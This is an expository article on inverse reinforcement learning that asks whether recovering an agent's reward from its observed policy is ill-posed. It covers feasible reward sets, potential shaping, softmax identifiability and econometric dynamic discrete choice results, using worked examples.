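# Is inverse reinforcement learning fundamentally ill-posed, even when the whole policy is observed?

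## What does inverse reinforcement learning try to recover, and when is such a problem ill-posed?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring an agent's reward function from its policy or its observed behaviour (Arora and Doshi, 2018, *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). The agent may be a person, an animal, a firm or a machine. Its reward function assigns a number to each situation, or to each act in a situation, and the theory assumes that the agent acts to maximise the total over time. Roboticists use IRL to give machines goals that nobody knows how to write down by hand, and economists use a closely related method to estimate preferences. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), the largest published application is a model of route preferences with 360 million parameters, which a team working with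 Google Maps fitted to 110 million trips.

Nearly everyone who introduces inverse reinforcement learning warns that the problem is ill-posed because many different rewards explain the same behaviour. What this means depends on a few definitions, which a very small example is enough to make precise.

### A box with two rooms

A mouse lives in a box with two rooms, a nest and a larder, with a door between them. At each step the mouse can stay where it is or push the door. Staying always works. Pushing gets it into the other room six times in ten; otherwise the door sticks and the mouse remains where it was.

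The rooms are the *states* and the two things the mouse can do are its *actions*. The 0.6 and 0.4 are *transition probabilities*, written P(s′ | s, a), which give the chance that the next state is s′ if the agent takes action a in state s. The agent also has a *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the value of a future reward once for each step of delay. For this mouse γ is 0.5, so a crumb at the next step is worth half a crumb now. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call these four things together the *environment*. Adding a reward to an environment gives a Markov decision process, the standard model of choice over time under uncertainty. Here the reward is 1 when the mouse ends a step in the larder and 0 when it ends one in the nest.

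A *policy* is a rule that gives the agent's action, or its action probabilities, in every state. To find the best one, let V(s), the *value function*, stand for the discounted reward the agent can expect from state s onwards if it acts as well as possible. Let Q(s, a), the *action-value function*, stand for the same quantity if the agent takes action a now and acts as well as possible afterwards. Then

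Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)  and  V(s) = the largest Q(s, a) in state s,

where r(s, a) is the expected immediate reward and the sum runs over the possible next states. In the larder, staying pays 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, which is 2. In the nest, a push pays 0.6 × (1 + 0.5 × 2) if the door opens, plus 0.4 × 0.5 × V(nest) if it does not, and solving for V(nest) gives 1.5. The other entries follow in the same way.

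| State | Q(stay) | Q(push) | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nest | 0.75 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Larder | 2.00 | 1.25 | 2.00 |

The best policy is to push in the nest and stay in the larder.

That calculation, from reward to policy, is the forward problem. Rawat and Rust explain that exactly one value function satisfies these equations, and that repeated substitution converges to it from any starting guess. In the inverse problem, an observer who knows the environment sees the mouse push in the nest and stay in the larder, and has to infer what the two rooms are worth to it.

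### Two models of the agent

Any inference from behaviour to reward needs an assumption about how the agent turns rewards into behaviour. Two assumptions dominate the literature.

An *optimal agent* always takes an action with the highest Q. Unless two actions tie, it does the same thing every time it is in the same state, so the observer learns which action is best there but not by how much. This model fits real data badly because different people in the same recorded situation choose differently, and a single deterministic rule cannot explain that.

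A *softmax agent* maximises its reward plus a bonus for keeping its choices unpredictable. The bonus is λ times the entropy of its action probabilities, where entropy measures how evenly the agent spreads its choices and λ > 0 sets the bonus's weight. The agent therefore takes action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/λ), where Q now includes future bonuses as well as future rewards. Better actions are more likely, and no action has probability zero. In the mouse's box, the better action's Q-value is 0.75 higher than the worse one's in both rooms, and the entropy bonus leaves that gap unchanged because it is the same in each room. The softmax mouse therefore makes the better choice about 68% of the time with λ = 1, 95% with λ = 0.25, and more than 99.9% with λ = 0.1. As λ approaches zero, the softmax agent becomes the optimal agent. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement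 learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) uses this limit to connect the two models.

Economists derived the same formula from different assumptions. In their dynamic discrete choice models, the agent is strictly optimal, but its payoffs include small random shocks that it sees and the observer does not. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that when these shocks follow a Gumbel distribution, the two models give identical choice probabilities. No record of states and actions could then distinguish them, and the mathematics of identification is the same for both. Rawat and Rust find the economists' model more plausible for people, since it is not clear why anyone should care about the entropy of their own behaviour.

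### What the observer sees

Amin and Singh distinguish two kinds of evidence. Under *policy observation*, the observer knows what the agent does in every state, without sampling error. Under *trajectory observation*, the observer sees only sequences of visited states and actions. In practice, people have trajectories, which can leave much of the policy unobserved. For example, an optimal mouse that starts in the larder stays there, so its trajectory doesn't show what it would do in the nest.

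The gap between the two is easier to close for a softmax agent. Cao and colleagues point out that one can estimate the agent's policy by counting how often it took each action in each state and dividing by the number of visits to that state. If every state is reachable from every other, a softmax agent will eventually take every action in every state, so one long enough trajectory reveals its whole policy and the transition probabilities.

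Policy observation is unrealistic, but it is the right assumption for testing whether a problem is ill-posed, because any ambiguity that remains under it cannot be due to scarce data. If two rewards lead to the same policy, the data have the same distribution under both, so no estimation method can tell them apart, however much data it has. Kang calls this "a fact about the model", as opposed to a defect of some estimator.

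### What a reward may depend on

"The reward function" can mean three different kinds of function. R(s) depends only on the state, as in the example of the mouse's larder. R(s, a) also depends on the action, so it can include the effort of pushing a stiff door. R(s, a, s′) depends on the next state as well. With two rooms and two actions, specifying these functions takes two, four and eight numbers, respectively.

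Suppose a wire in the doorway gives the mouse a shock, worth −0.5, each time it passes through. This reward has the form R(s, a, s′). Since six pushes in ten succeed, the shock contributes −0.3 per push on average, and a mouse that felt no shock but disliked pushing by exactly 0.3 would behave identically. Cao and colleagues point out that, in any one fixed environment, R(s, a, s′) adds nothing to R(s, a), because one can always average over the next state. But if oiling the hinges makes the door open nine times in ten, the shock contributes −0.45 per push while the dislike of pushing still contributes −0.3, so the two rewards are no longer equivalent.

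A theorem about one kind of reward function does not automatically hold for another, so whether IRL is ill-posed depends on which kind is meant. Amin and Singh use R(s), which they interpret as the reward for arriving at state s. Cao and colleagues mainly use R(s, a), which also depends on the action a and so has many more unknowns for the same number of states. Much of the apparent disagreement in the field comes from applying a result about one kind of reward to the other.

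### Why the policy is not enough

An observer who only wants to copy the mouse needs its policy, not its reward. The reward matters when the environment changes. Suppose someone fits a trapdoor in the larder that drops the mouse into the nest whenever it stands still. An observer relying on the old policy would predict that the mouse stands still in the larder and falls. An observer who knew that the mouse values being in the larder would predict that it starts pushing at the door, because the door sticks four times in ten and each failed push gives the mouse another step in the larder.

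Economists call this argument the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who wrote in 1976 that people's decision rules change when government policy changes, so a model fitted to past decisions will mispredict new ones. Cao and colleagues give it as the reason for seeking the specific reward an agent faces, rather than any reward that reproduces its present behaviour. Rawat and Rust give a real example. Denmark has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world, and has varied the rate so little that past data show almost nothing about what a cut would do. Gillingham and colleagues (2022) instead estimated Danish car owners' preferences, then computed how they would buy and trade cars under tax rates the country had never tried. They found that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol could leave most citizens better off, raise total revenue from cars and cut carbon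 dioxide emissions. Such predictions depend on the estimated preferences, so if two rewards both fit the old behaviour but imply different behaviour under the new policy, the observer has to know which is right.

### Hadamard's three conditions

In 1902 Jacques Hadamard set out three conditions for a problem to be *well-posed*: a solution exists, it is unique, and it is stable, meaning that small changes in the data produce only small changes in the solution. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics, under *Ill-posed problems*, defines a problem as ill-posed if it fails any of these. TU Berlin's *Hadamard Well-Posedness* states the conditions for inverting a forward map, which suits IRL. With the environment fixed, the forward map takes each reward to the policy it produces, and the question is whether recovering the reward from the policy meets all three conditions.

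In a single environment, the existence condition is easy to meet. A reward that is the same everywhere makes every policy optimal, so at least one reward always fits an optimal agent. The condition becomes restrictive when one reward has to explain the same agent in two environments, and Cao and colleagues allow for the possibility that no such reward exists.

Stability is also a practical concern. A softmax agent's Q-values differ by λ times the log-odds of its choices, and near certainty the log-odds are very sensitive to small errors in the estimated probabilities. With λ = 1, if an agent chooses one of two actions 99.95% of the time but an observer estimates 99.9%, the observer will infer a Q-value gap of 6.9 instead of 7.6. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats the effect of policy estimation error on the estimated reward as something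 any statistical guarantee has to control. The difficulty is different for an optimal agent, whose policy stays the same under most small changes in the reward but switches abruptly when a different action becomes optimal.

The dispute, though, is mainly over uniqueness. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) calls IRL "inherently ill-posed" because several rewards, including a reward of zero everywhere, explain the same behaviour. Economists call this the identification problem, and Rawat and Rust frame it as the question of whether the map from the agent's preferences and beliefs to its policy is invertible.

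The problem also becomes well-posed if the goal is to recover a set of rewards instead of a single one. *Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory* (2024) describes a line of work that seeks the *feasible set*, which contains every reward under which the assumed agent would behave as observed. This set is unique by definition. Finding it is useful, but anyone who needs to predict Danish car sales still has to know how much the rewards in the set differ.

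### A warning and a reply

The question predates the term "inverse reinforcement learning". In 1964 the control theorist Rudolf Kalman began the study of inverse optimal control by asking whether one could recover the coefficients of a quadratic cost function from watching a controller that minimises it. Economists took up similar questions in the 1970s. In machine learning, Cao and colleagues credit Stuart Russell with observing in 1998 that the problem is ill-posed. Two years later, Andrew Ng and Russell published the first algorithms for it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They used linear inequalities to characterise all the rewards that make a given policy optimal. They identified the size of this set of rewards, which they called degeneracy, as a key issue even when the observer knows the entire policy. To choose among the rewards, they preferred those that separate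 the observed policy as sharply as possible from the alternatives. They offered this as a natural heuristic and did not claim that it selects the agent's own reward.

By 2016, according to Amin and Singh, it was accepted that in a single fixed environment "the true reward function is fundamentally unidentifiable", and much of the earlier work had therefore gone into heuristics for choosing among the candidate rewards. They argue that this view conflates two kinds of ambiguity. *Representational unidentifiability* arises because a constant reward fits any behaviour, and because some changes to a reward's unit or baseline never affect what the agent does in any environment. No experiment can remove this ambiguity, but they think little is lost. *Experimental unidentifiability* remains only because the environments observed so far do not distinguish between two rewards. An experimenter who can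 put the same agent into other environments can remove it.

The two positions are strictly compatible, because the pessimistic claim concerns one environment and the reply concerns many. The dispute is over whether the ambiguity is fundamental to the relation between behaviour and reward, or arises only from observing the agent in one environment. Amin and Singh prove their strongest result for an optimal agent whose reward depends only on the state. The experimenter sees the agent's full policy and can place it under any transition probabilities.

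## Why do many rewards fit one fully observed optimal policy?

The pessimistic claim about a single environment rests on the linear inequalities that Ng and Russell derived in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. A reward R(s) fits an optimal agent's policy exactly when it satisfies these inequalities. Most of what people mean when they call the problem ill-posed follows from how little the inequalities rule out.

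### The Ng–Russell inequality

The reward is a column vector R, where R(s) is the reward for arriving in state s. For each action a, row s of the matrix P_a lists the probabilities of the next states when the agent takes a in s. Row s of the matrix P_π lists these probabilities for the action that the observed policy π takes in s.

Let W(s) be the worth of arriving in s: the reward for arriving, plus the discounted value of everything that follows if the agent keeps to π. Then

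W = R + γP_πW, and therefore W = (I − γP_π)^(-1) R,

where I is the identity matrix. Because γ is below 1, the inverse equals the sum I + γP_π + γ²P_π² + …. Its entry for states s and s′ is the number of visits to s′ that an agent now arriving in s can expect, with later visits discounted. Multiplying by R adds up the rewards on those visits.

Now suppose the agent takes action a once and then goes back to π. It can expect P_aW, which Amin and Singh identify as the Q-values of a under π. If it keeps to π from the start, it can expect P_πW. When π is optimal no single departure pays in any state, so

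(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)^(-1) R ≥ 0 for every action a.

The factor P_π − P_a is the difference between the transition probabilities under the agent's policy and those under action a. The remaining factors give the values of the possible next states.

The converse also holds. If no single departure improves on π, then the values of π satisfy V(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) in every state. The only solution to that equation is the best attainable values, so π is optimal. A reward therefore fits the policy exactly when it satisfies the inequality.

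Some authors give the reward for being in s instead of for arriving there, as Oh does when deriving the inequality in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The agent then receives R(s) whichever action it takes next, so R(s) cancels when actions are compared, and the condition on R stays the same.

### The shape of the feasible set

For the mouse in its box, let n be the reward of the nest and l the reward of the larder. The policy is to push in the nest and stay in the larder, which gives W(larder) = 2l and W(nest) = 1.25n + 0.75l. In both rooms, the condition for this policy to be optimal is the same, 0.75(l − n) ≥ 0. A complete record of the mouse's policy therefore shows only that it likes the larder at least as much as the nest. With two rooms, that is almost everything there is to know about the reward, because its only other features are its unit and its baseline, but with more states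 the policy leaves much more undetermined.

In general, d states and k actions give d(k − 1) inequalities that could exclude a reward, since comparing an action with itself always gives 0 ≥ 0. Each inequality is linear in R with zero on the right-hand side, so the rewards that satisfy it lie on one side of a flat boundary through the origin. The feasible set contains the rewards that satisfy every inequality. If two rewards are in it, so are their sum and any positive multiple of either, which makes it a convex cone. *Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces* (2024) proves that the set is still a convex cone when states and actions are continuous.

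A cone is unbounded, which makes computation awkward. Amin and Singh therefore require every R(s) to lie between a fixed minimum and maximum, which turns the cone into a polytope, a bounded shape with flat sides and finitely many corners. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) obtains a polytope by requiring the rewards to be non-negative and sum to one. The analyst chooses these limits independently of the agent's behaviour.

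In *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Niekum (2018) describe an agent that crosses a grid of six cells, each white or grey, towards an exit. Its reward depends only on the colour of the cell. The full policy shows that both colours carry negative rewards and that grey is bad enough to justify a detour from the top right corner. The pairs of rewards that meet these conditions form a wedge in the plane. A single demonstration from a less informative starting cell leaves a wider wedge, which includes equal rewards for the two colours.

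Every such cone contains the zero reward, which makes every inequality 0 ≥ 0. It also contains every other constant reward, because a constant reward makes W the same in every state and each row of P_π and P_a sums to one, so P_πW = P_aW. An algorithm required only to find a reward that fits can therefore return zero and be formally correct.

More data will not rule out the zero reward. Amin and Singh point out that an indifferent agent may do anything, including exactly what some motivated agent would do. An algorithm that always recognised indifference would therefore misjudge the motivated agent, and they do not require the algorithm to identify the indifferent one correctly. One could instead require the observed policy to be the only optimal one. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that strict inequalities guarantee this. These inequalities exclude the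 zero reward, but any reward that satisfies them still does when divided by a million, so the gain is small.

### A hub with two exits

An observer could tolerate not knowing the reward's unit and baseline, but a more serious ambiguity arises with only four states. From a hub h, one action leads to x and the other to y, and both are absorbing, meaning the agent never leaves them. A fourth state, w, leads to x whatever the agent does. With a discount factor of 0.8, arriving in x is worth R(x) × (1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + …), or 5R(x), and arriving in y is worth 5R(y).

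In state h, the agent picks x. Its action makes a difference only in that state, so all the inequalities reduce to R(x) ≥ R(y), a single constraint on four unknown numbers. With rewards listed in the order (h, w, x, y), both (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 0.9) fit. They differ by more than a change of units, since each runs from 0 to 1. In Amin and Singh's terms, the ambiguity is experimental. Watching for longer would not help, because the agent would only pick x again.

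If the direct passage is blocked, the action that used to lead to x leads to w instead, and the agent reaches x one step later. With no reward at w, that route is worth 0.8 × 5 = 4.

| Reward (h, w, x, y) | Worth of going through w to x | Worth of going to y | Predicted choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1, 0) | 4 | 0 | w |
| (0, 0, 1, 0.9) | 4 | 4.5 | y |

The two rewards both fit everything the observer saw but lead to different predictions in the first new situation. With R(w) = 0 and R(x) = 1, the prediction switches when R(y) passes 0.8, but the old policy shows only that R(y) is at most 1. The reward of w also matters, since R(w) = −1 would lower the value of the longer route from 4 to 3, and the old policy puts no limit on R(w).

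The lesson of this small example applies generally. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) stress in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* that the rewards in a feasible set can lead to different optimal policies in a new environment, even when the observer knows the old policy exactly.

### Potential shaping

When the reward may depend on actions or next states, even more rewards fit the same optimal policy. People discovered this while working on a different problem, how to add hints to a reward so that an agent learns faster. In the slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) describes how such hints can go wrong. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) rewarded an agent on a bicycle for driving towards a goal but did not punish it for driving away, and it learned to ride in circles of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

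Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, asked which extra rewards can guide an agent without changing its optimal policy. Their answer was potential shaping, which gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step from s to s′. This generally rewards moves towards states of higher potential and penalises moves away from them.

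To see why it is safe, follow the agent through any sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂, … and add up the discounted extras:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) in the next, and so on, so after T steps only γ^TΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) is left. With finitely many states, Φ is bounded, so γ^TΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero as T grows and the added terms sum to −Φ(s₀). This sum depends on the agent's starting state but not on its actions.

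Under any policy, Q(s, a) therefore becomes Q(s, a) − Φ(s). The values of all actions in a given state shift by the same amount, so the best action remains the best. The gaps between these values do not change, which is why, as Klassen notes, nearly optimal policies stay nearly optimal.

Shaping can make one motive look like another. The original mouse earned 1 whenever it ended a step in the larder. If the larder has a potential of 1 and the nest a potential of 0, with γ = 0.5 as before, the shaped mouse earns 1.5 for entering the larder and 0.5 for each further step there, and loses 1 for leaving. The original mouse seems to like being in the larder, while the shaped mouse seems to like entering it and hate leaving. But in both rooms the better action is still better by exactly 0.75, so the two mice behave identically.

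Setting Φ equal to the value function V is more damaging. Averaged over where each action leads, the shaped reward is then 0 for the action the mouse already takes and −0.75 for the alternative. This reward fits the policy perfectly but only restates it, and nothing in it refers to the larder. Once the larder has a trapdoor, an observer who had settled on this reward would do no better than one who had copied the policy. More generally, Rawat and Rust point out that rewards R(s, a) differing by averaged shaping give the same policy under the old transition probabilities but can give different policies under new ones.

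For rewards R(s, a) one can write down the whole feasible set. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* does so for problems that end after a fixed number of steps, and credits Metelli and colleagues (2021) with the discounted version:

r(s, a) = V(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) − A(s, a).

Here V can be any function of the state, and A(s, a) is zero for the action the agent takes and any non-negative number for an action it avoids. The terms in V amount to shaping a reward of zero. With d states and k actions, the reward has dk entries. The formula has d free values of V and d(k − 1) penalties for avoided actions, which is also dk in total. Observing the entire policy therefore fixes the sign of the penalties but doesn't reduce the number of unknowns.

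The 1999 theorem also has a converse. According to the abstract of *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, any change other than shaping or positive rescaling may make the agent act suboptimally without more knowledge of the environment. Within one known environment, more changes keep the same policies optimal, as the free penalties show. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) characterises this larger class for rewards R(s, a, s′). Two rewards share their optimal policies in a given environment when some function of the state can serve as the second reward's value function, with exactly the same actions best as under the first.

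The ambiguity at the hub comes from slack in the inequalities, because an optimal agent makes the same choice whether that choice is better by a lot or a little. Shaping does not cause it. If the reward may depend only on the state the agent arrives in, the added term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) is allowed only when Φ is constant, because otherwise it depends on the state the agent came from. Shaping then only adds the same constant to every reward.

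### Picking one reward from the set

One could report the whole feasible set instead of choosing one reward, but *Reward Compatibility* (2025) shows that one cannot estimate the set efficiently when the state space is large, even if the transition probabilities have a linear structure. An engineer training a robot also needs a single reward. Each standard method selects one using a criterion that does not come from the observed behaviour, so the objection remains that other rewards fit the data equally well.

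Ng and Russell chose the reward that maximised a margin minus a penalty. The margin is how much better the observed action is than the next-best action, summed over states. The penalty is proportional to the total size of the rewards, so it favours sparse rewards, which are zero in most states. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* reproduces one of the rewards they used, which is nonzero in only one state.

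At the hub the margin is 5(R(x) − R(y)). If rewards must lie between −1 and 1 and the penalty is less than 5 per unit of reward, the rule selects (0, 0, 1, −1), an agent that dislikes y exactly as much as it likes x. If the penalty is more than 5, the rule selects zero everywhere. The agent's behavior is the same in both cases, and only the analyst's penalty differs. Dong (2026), in *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, describes a common variant that requires the observed action to win by one unit, allows shortfalls with a penalty, and then chooses the smallest reward weights that meet these conditions. There the analyst picks the size of the margin directly. Rawat and Rust relay an objection from Ziebart and colleagues (2010) that all margin methods treat the demonstration as clearly best, although real demonstrations are noisy and sometimes poor.

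Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, aimed to match the expert's performance rather than recover its reward. They assume the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the state, such as speed or distance from the kerb. A policy that accumulates the same discounted amount of each feature as the expert then earns the same total reward, whatever the weights are. Their algorithm therefore performs nearly as well as the expert, although they acknowledge that it may never recover the expert's reward. This works very well for copying an expert in a fixed environment. But after the passage at the hub is blocked, the agent can no longer match the expert's original feature totals. It used to collect five discounted visits to x, and can now collect either four to x and one to w, or five to y. Ranking these alternatives requires the reward weights,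 which the method may not have recovered.

Maximum entropy methods start from the same matching condition. Many policies may meet it, and Ziebart and colleagues choose the one whose actions are least predictable, to avoid assuming more structure than is needed to match the data. The solution is a softmax policy whose reward weights are the Lagrange multipliers on the matching conditions. Rawat and Rust report that an early version predicted nearly 80% of the held-out routes of Pittsburgh taxi drivers. But the method replaces the optimal agent with a softmax agent, which sometimes takes y under any finite reward, so it cannot exactly fit an agent that always takes x. The fit keeps improving as the gap between R(x) and R(y) grows, so the estimate depends on where the algorithm stops or on how heavily the analyst penalises large weights.

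Instead of choosing a reward, a cautious planner might look for the policy with the smallest worst-case loss over the whole feasible set. At the altered hub, with rewards between −1 and 1, the agent can lose at most 2 relative to its best option by going through w, but can lose 10 by going to y, so the planner would choose w. This is a reasonable way to act on someone's behalf, and the loss is only 0.5 if the true reward is (0, 0, 1, 0.9), but it wrongly predicts what an agent with that reward would do. Lazzati and Metelli show that without bounds on the reward, the worst-case loss is infinite for every policy.

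Added assumptions are most explicit in Bayesian methods, where the analyst assigns each reward a prior probability and uses the observed behaviour to update it to a posterior. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), who introduced the approach, also showed that Ng and Russell's margin rule gives the most probable reward under a Laplacian prior, which concentrates on sparse rewards. Rawat and Rust conclude that using the margin rule already meant assuming sparsity.

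A flat prior over rewards does not solve the problem, because it favours some policies over others. Lazzati and Metelli show that if every reward between −1 and 1 is equally likely, some policies are more likely than others before anyone has observed anything. The mouse's box gives an extreme case when only the rooms carry reward. Half of all rewards favour the larder and half the nest, so the policy of staying put in both rooms has probability zero, although it is one of only four deterministic policies. Lazzati and Metelli call this a bias, which is debatable, because a mouse that cared only about rooms would have no reason to stay put in both. They construct priors that spread probability evenly over policies, though doing so is still the analyst's choice. They then plan with the average of the rewards that fit, which minimises the expected loss because a policy's value is linear in the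 reward.

An observer's prior can greatly change its predictions about the agent. Suppose a Bayesian observer's prior treats the rewards of the four states at the hub as independent and uniform between 0 and 1. After seeing the agent choose x over y, the observer gives the agent a 93% chance of taking the longer route through w when the direct passage closes. If the observer instead believes w is unpleasant and fixes its reward at −1, leaving the rest of the prior unchanged, the chance falls to 45%. The agent's recorded behaviour is the same in both calculations and includes no choice in which w was an option.

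## Does a softmax agent reveal its reward in a single environment?

At the hub with two exits, a softmax agent's action probabilities depend on how much better one exit is than the other. Arriving in x is still worth 5R(x) and arriving in y 5R(y), plus future entropy bonuses that are the same in both places, so with λ = 1 the odds of x over y are exp(5(R(x) − R(y))). The agent picks x 99.3% of the time under the reward (0, 0, 1, 0), but only 62% of the time under (0, 0, 1, 0.9). An observer who knows the action probabilities can therefore tell these two rewards apart, although an optimal agent picks x every time under both.

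The same thing happens in every state. For any two actions a and b,

λ log [π(a | s) / π(b | s)] = Q(s, a) − Q(s, b),

so a softmax agent's policy gives the exact gap between two Q-values, where an optimal agent's policy gives only its sign. Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, complain that the stock example of ill-posedness, a constant reward that fits any behaviour, has misled people for this reason. A softmax agent with a constant reward chooses evenly among its actions, so a constant reward fits one policy and no other.

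But these equalities only compare actions within one state, and each Q-value adds the immediate reward to the discounted value of what follows. An agent may favour an action because its immediate reward is high or because it leads to high rewards later, but the agent's choice probabilities depend only on the total.

### Any value function will do

Cao and colleagues work out exactly how much this leaves open. Take a policy π that gives every action a positive probability, and any function v that assigns a number to each state. Then

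r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′) + v(s)

is a reward for which the softmax agent's policy is π and its value function is v. No other reward has both properties.

The proof needs two facts about softmax agents. The value function satisfies

V(s) = λ log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/λ), where Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

and the first sum runs over the actions. The policy is π(a | s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/λ).

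If a reward r produces π, taking logarithms of the policy gives λ log π(a | s) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) − V(s). Solving for r gives the formula above with v = V, so every reward that produces π has this form.

Conversely, suppose the formula defines r for an arbitrary function v. If we try v as the value function, the v(s′) terms cancel, leaving Q(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s). The right-hand side of the value equation is then v(s) + λ log Σ π(a | s), which equals v(s) because the probabilities sum to one, so v solves the equation.

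It is also the only solution. Suppose the largest difference between two solutions in any state is D. Their Q-values then differ by at most γD. The logarithm of a sum of exponentials changes by no more than the largest change in its inputs, so the two solutions also differ by at most γD. Since γ is below 1, D must be zero. The agent's value function is therefore v, and its policy is exp(log π(a | s)), which is π.

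The formula for an optimal agent is the same except that the penalties A(s, a) can be any non-negative numbers for avoided actions. A softmax agent's choice probabilities fix the penalties at −λ log π(a | s), but the value function can still be any function of the state.

Counting unknowns and constraints gives the same answer. With d states and k actions, there are dk unknown rewards. The policy gives k − 1 independent probabilities in each state, or d(k − 1) in total, which leaves d numbers free, one for each value v(s). One of these degrees of freedom is harmless, since adding c to every v(s) only adds (1 − γ)c to every reward, but the other d − 1 change the rewards by more than a constant.

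The observer also has to know λ. Multiplying the rewards and λ by the same factor leaves the policy unchanged, so an observer cannot separate the strength of an agent's preferences from its preference for randomness by its choices alone. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, follow the usual practice of setting λ to 1 and measuring rewards in those units.

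### An even choice with two explanations

The smallest example has two states, 1 and 2, and two actions, "stay" and "switch", which always succeed. Let λ = 1 and γ = 0.9, and suppose the agent chooses each action half the time in both states. The obvious explanation is that the reward is zero everywhere. All Q-values are then equal, so the agent chooses evenly, and its value in each state is log 2 / (1 − 0.9) = 6.93, all from entropy bonuses.

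Now choose v(1) = 0 and v(2) = 1 instead. Since log ½ = −0.693, the formula gives these rewards:

| State | Action | Reward | Discounted value of next state | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | stay | −0.693 | 0 | −0.693 |
| 1 | switch | −1.593 | 0.9 | −0.693 |
| 2 | stay | −0.593 | 0.9 | 0.307 |
| 2 | switch | 0.307 | 0 | 0.307 |

The two Q-values in each state are equal, so the agent again chooses evenly. The soft values are also correct, since log(2e^(−0.693)) = 0 in state 1 and log(2e^(0.307)) = 0.693 + 0.307 = 1 in state 2.

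Under this lopsided reward, the agent gets 0.9 less for leaving state 1 than for staying there, and 0.9 more for leaving state 2 than for staying. The difference in future value exactly offsets each of these, because being in state 2 is worth 1 more than being in state 1, and discounting reduces that to 0.9. So watching the agent in this environment, for however long, can't reveal that its reward is lopsided.

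Cao and colleagues found the same problem numerically. They generated a random environment with ten states and five actions, and gave an algorithm the exact transition probabilities and the exact policy of a softmax agent with γ = 0.95, so there was no sampling error. The algorithm searched for a reward whose policy matched the agent's. From six random starting points, the mismatch fell almost to zero, but the search did not recover the true reward, because the policy left 10 degrees of freedom among the 50 unknown rewards.

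Setting v = 0 in the formula directly gives one member of the feasible set, r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s), which is higher for actions the agent is more likely to take. Rawat and Rust call this the trivial estimator. It fits every policy perfectly and differs from the true reward by a shaping term. An agent with this reward has value zero in every state, so it has no reason to look ahead. Cao and colleagues observe that many maximum entropy methods implicitly set v = 0 when they model the probability of an action as proportional to the exponential of its immediate reward.

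### The economists' version

Economists derived most of these results first, using dynamic discrete choice models. With Gumbel shocks, the choice probabilities in these models are those of a softmax agent. Rust built such a model in 1987 to study when a bus company replaces its engines. Hotz and Miller showed in 1993 that the logarithms of choice probabilities give the differences between Q-values. Economists still call this equality, which appears at the start of this section, Hotz–Miller inversion. Rawat and Rust trace the negative result to Hotz and Miller's paper, Rust's 1994 survey, and Magnac and Thesmar (2002). Kang credits Magnac and Thesmar with proving that two rewards with the same choice probabilities must differ by a function of the state minus its discounted expectation. Nineteen years later, Cao and colleagues proved the same result for entropy-regularised agents. Kim and colleagues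 remark that the econometric work was "not widely known" among inverse reinforcement learning researchers.

Recent papers restate the result more often than they add to it. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* uses it as the starting point for estimation. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends it to continuous states and actions over a fixed number of steps. In that setting, changing the reward on state-action pairs that the agent visits with probability zero also makes no difference.

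Economists, unlike many machine learning researchers, treated the theorem as a list of what the analyst has to supply. A second environment or discount factor can provide the missing d − 1 numbers, but economists rarely have either, so they make assumptions about the reward instead. Some of these assumptions work only if the environment meets a condition, which the observer can check from the transition probabilities. All of them are also claims about the agent, which the observed policy may contradict but cannot confirm.

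### Rewards that depend only on the state

Suppose the agent cares where it is and not what it does there. The formula for r(s, a) must then give the same number for every action in a state. Subtracting the formula for action b from the formula for action a removes both r(s) and v(s):

λ log [π(a | s) / π(b | s)] = γ Σ [P(s′ | s, a) − P(s′ | s, b)] v(s′).

These equations are linear, and v is the only unknown. Cao and colleagues prove that some state-only reward fits the policy if and only if the equations have a solution. In that case, the reward is identified up to a constant if and only if constant functions are the only functions of the state whose expected value at the next step does not depend on the action, whatever the current state.

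In the two-state example, state 1 gives 0 = 0.9(v(2) − v(1)), so v is constant, and therefore the reward is too. The assumption thus rules out the explanation with unequal rewards.

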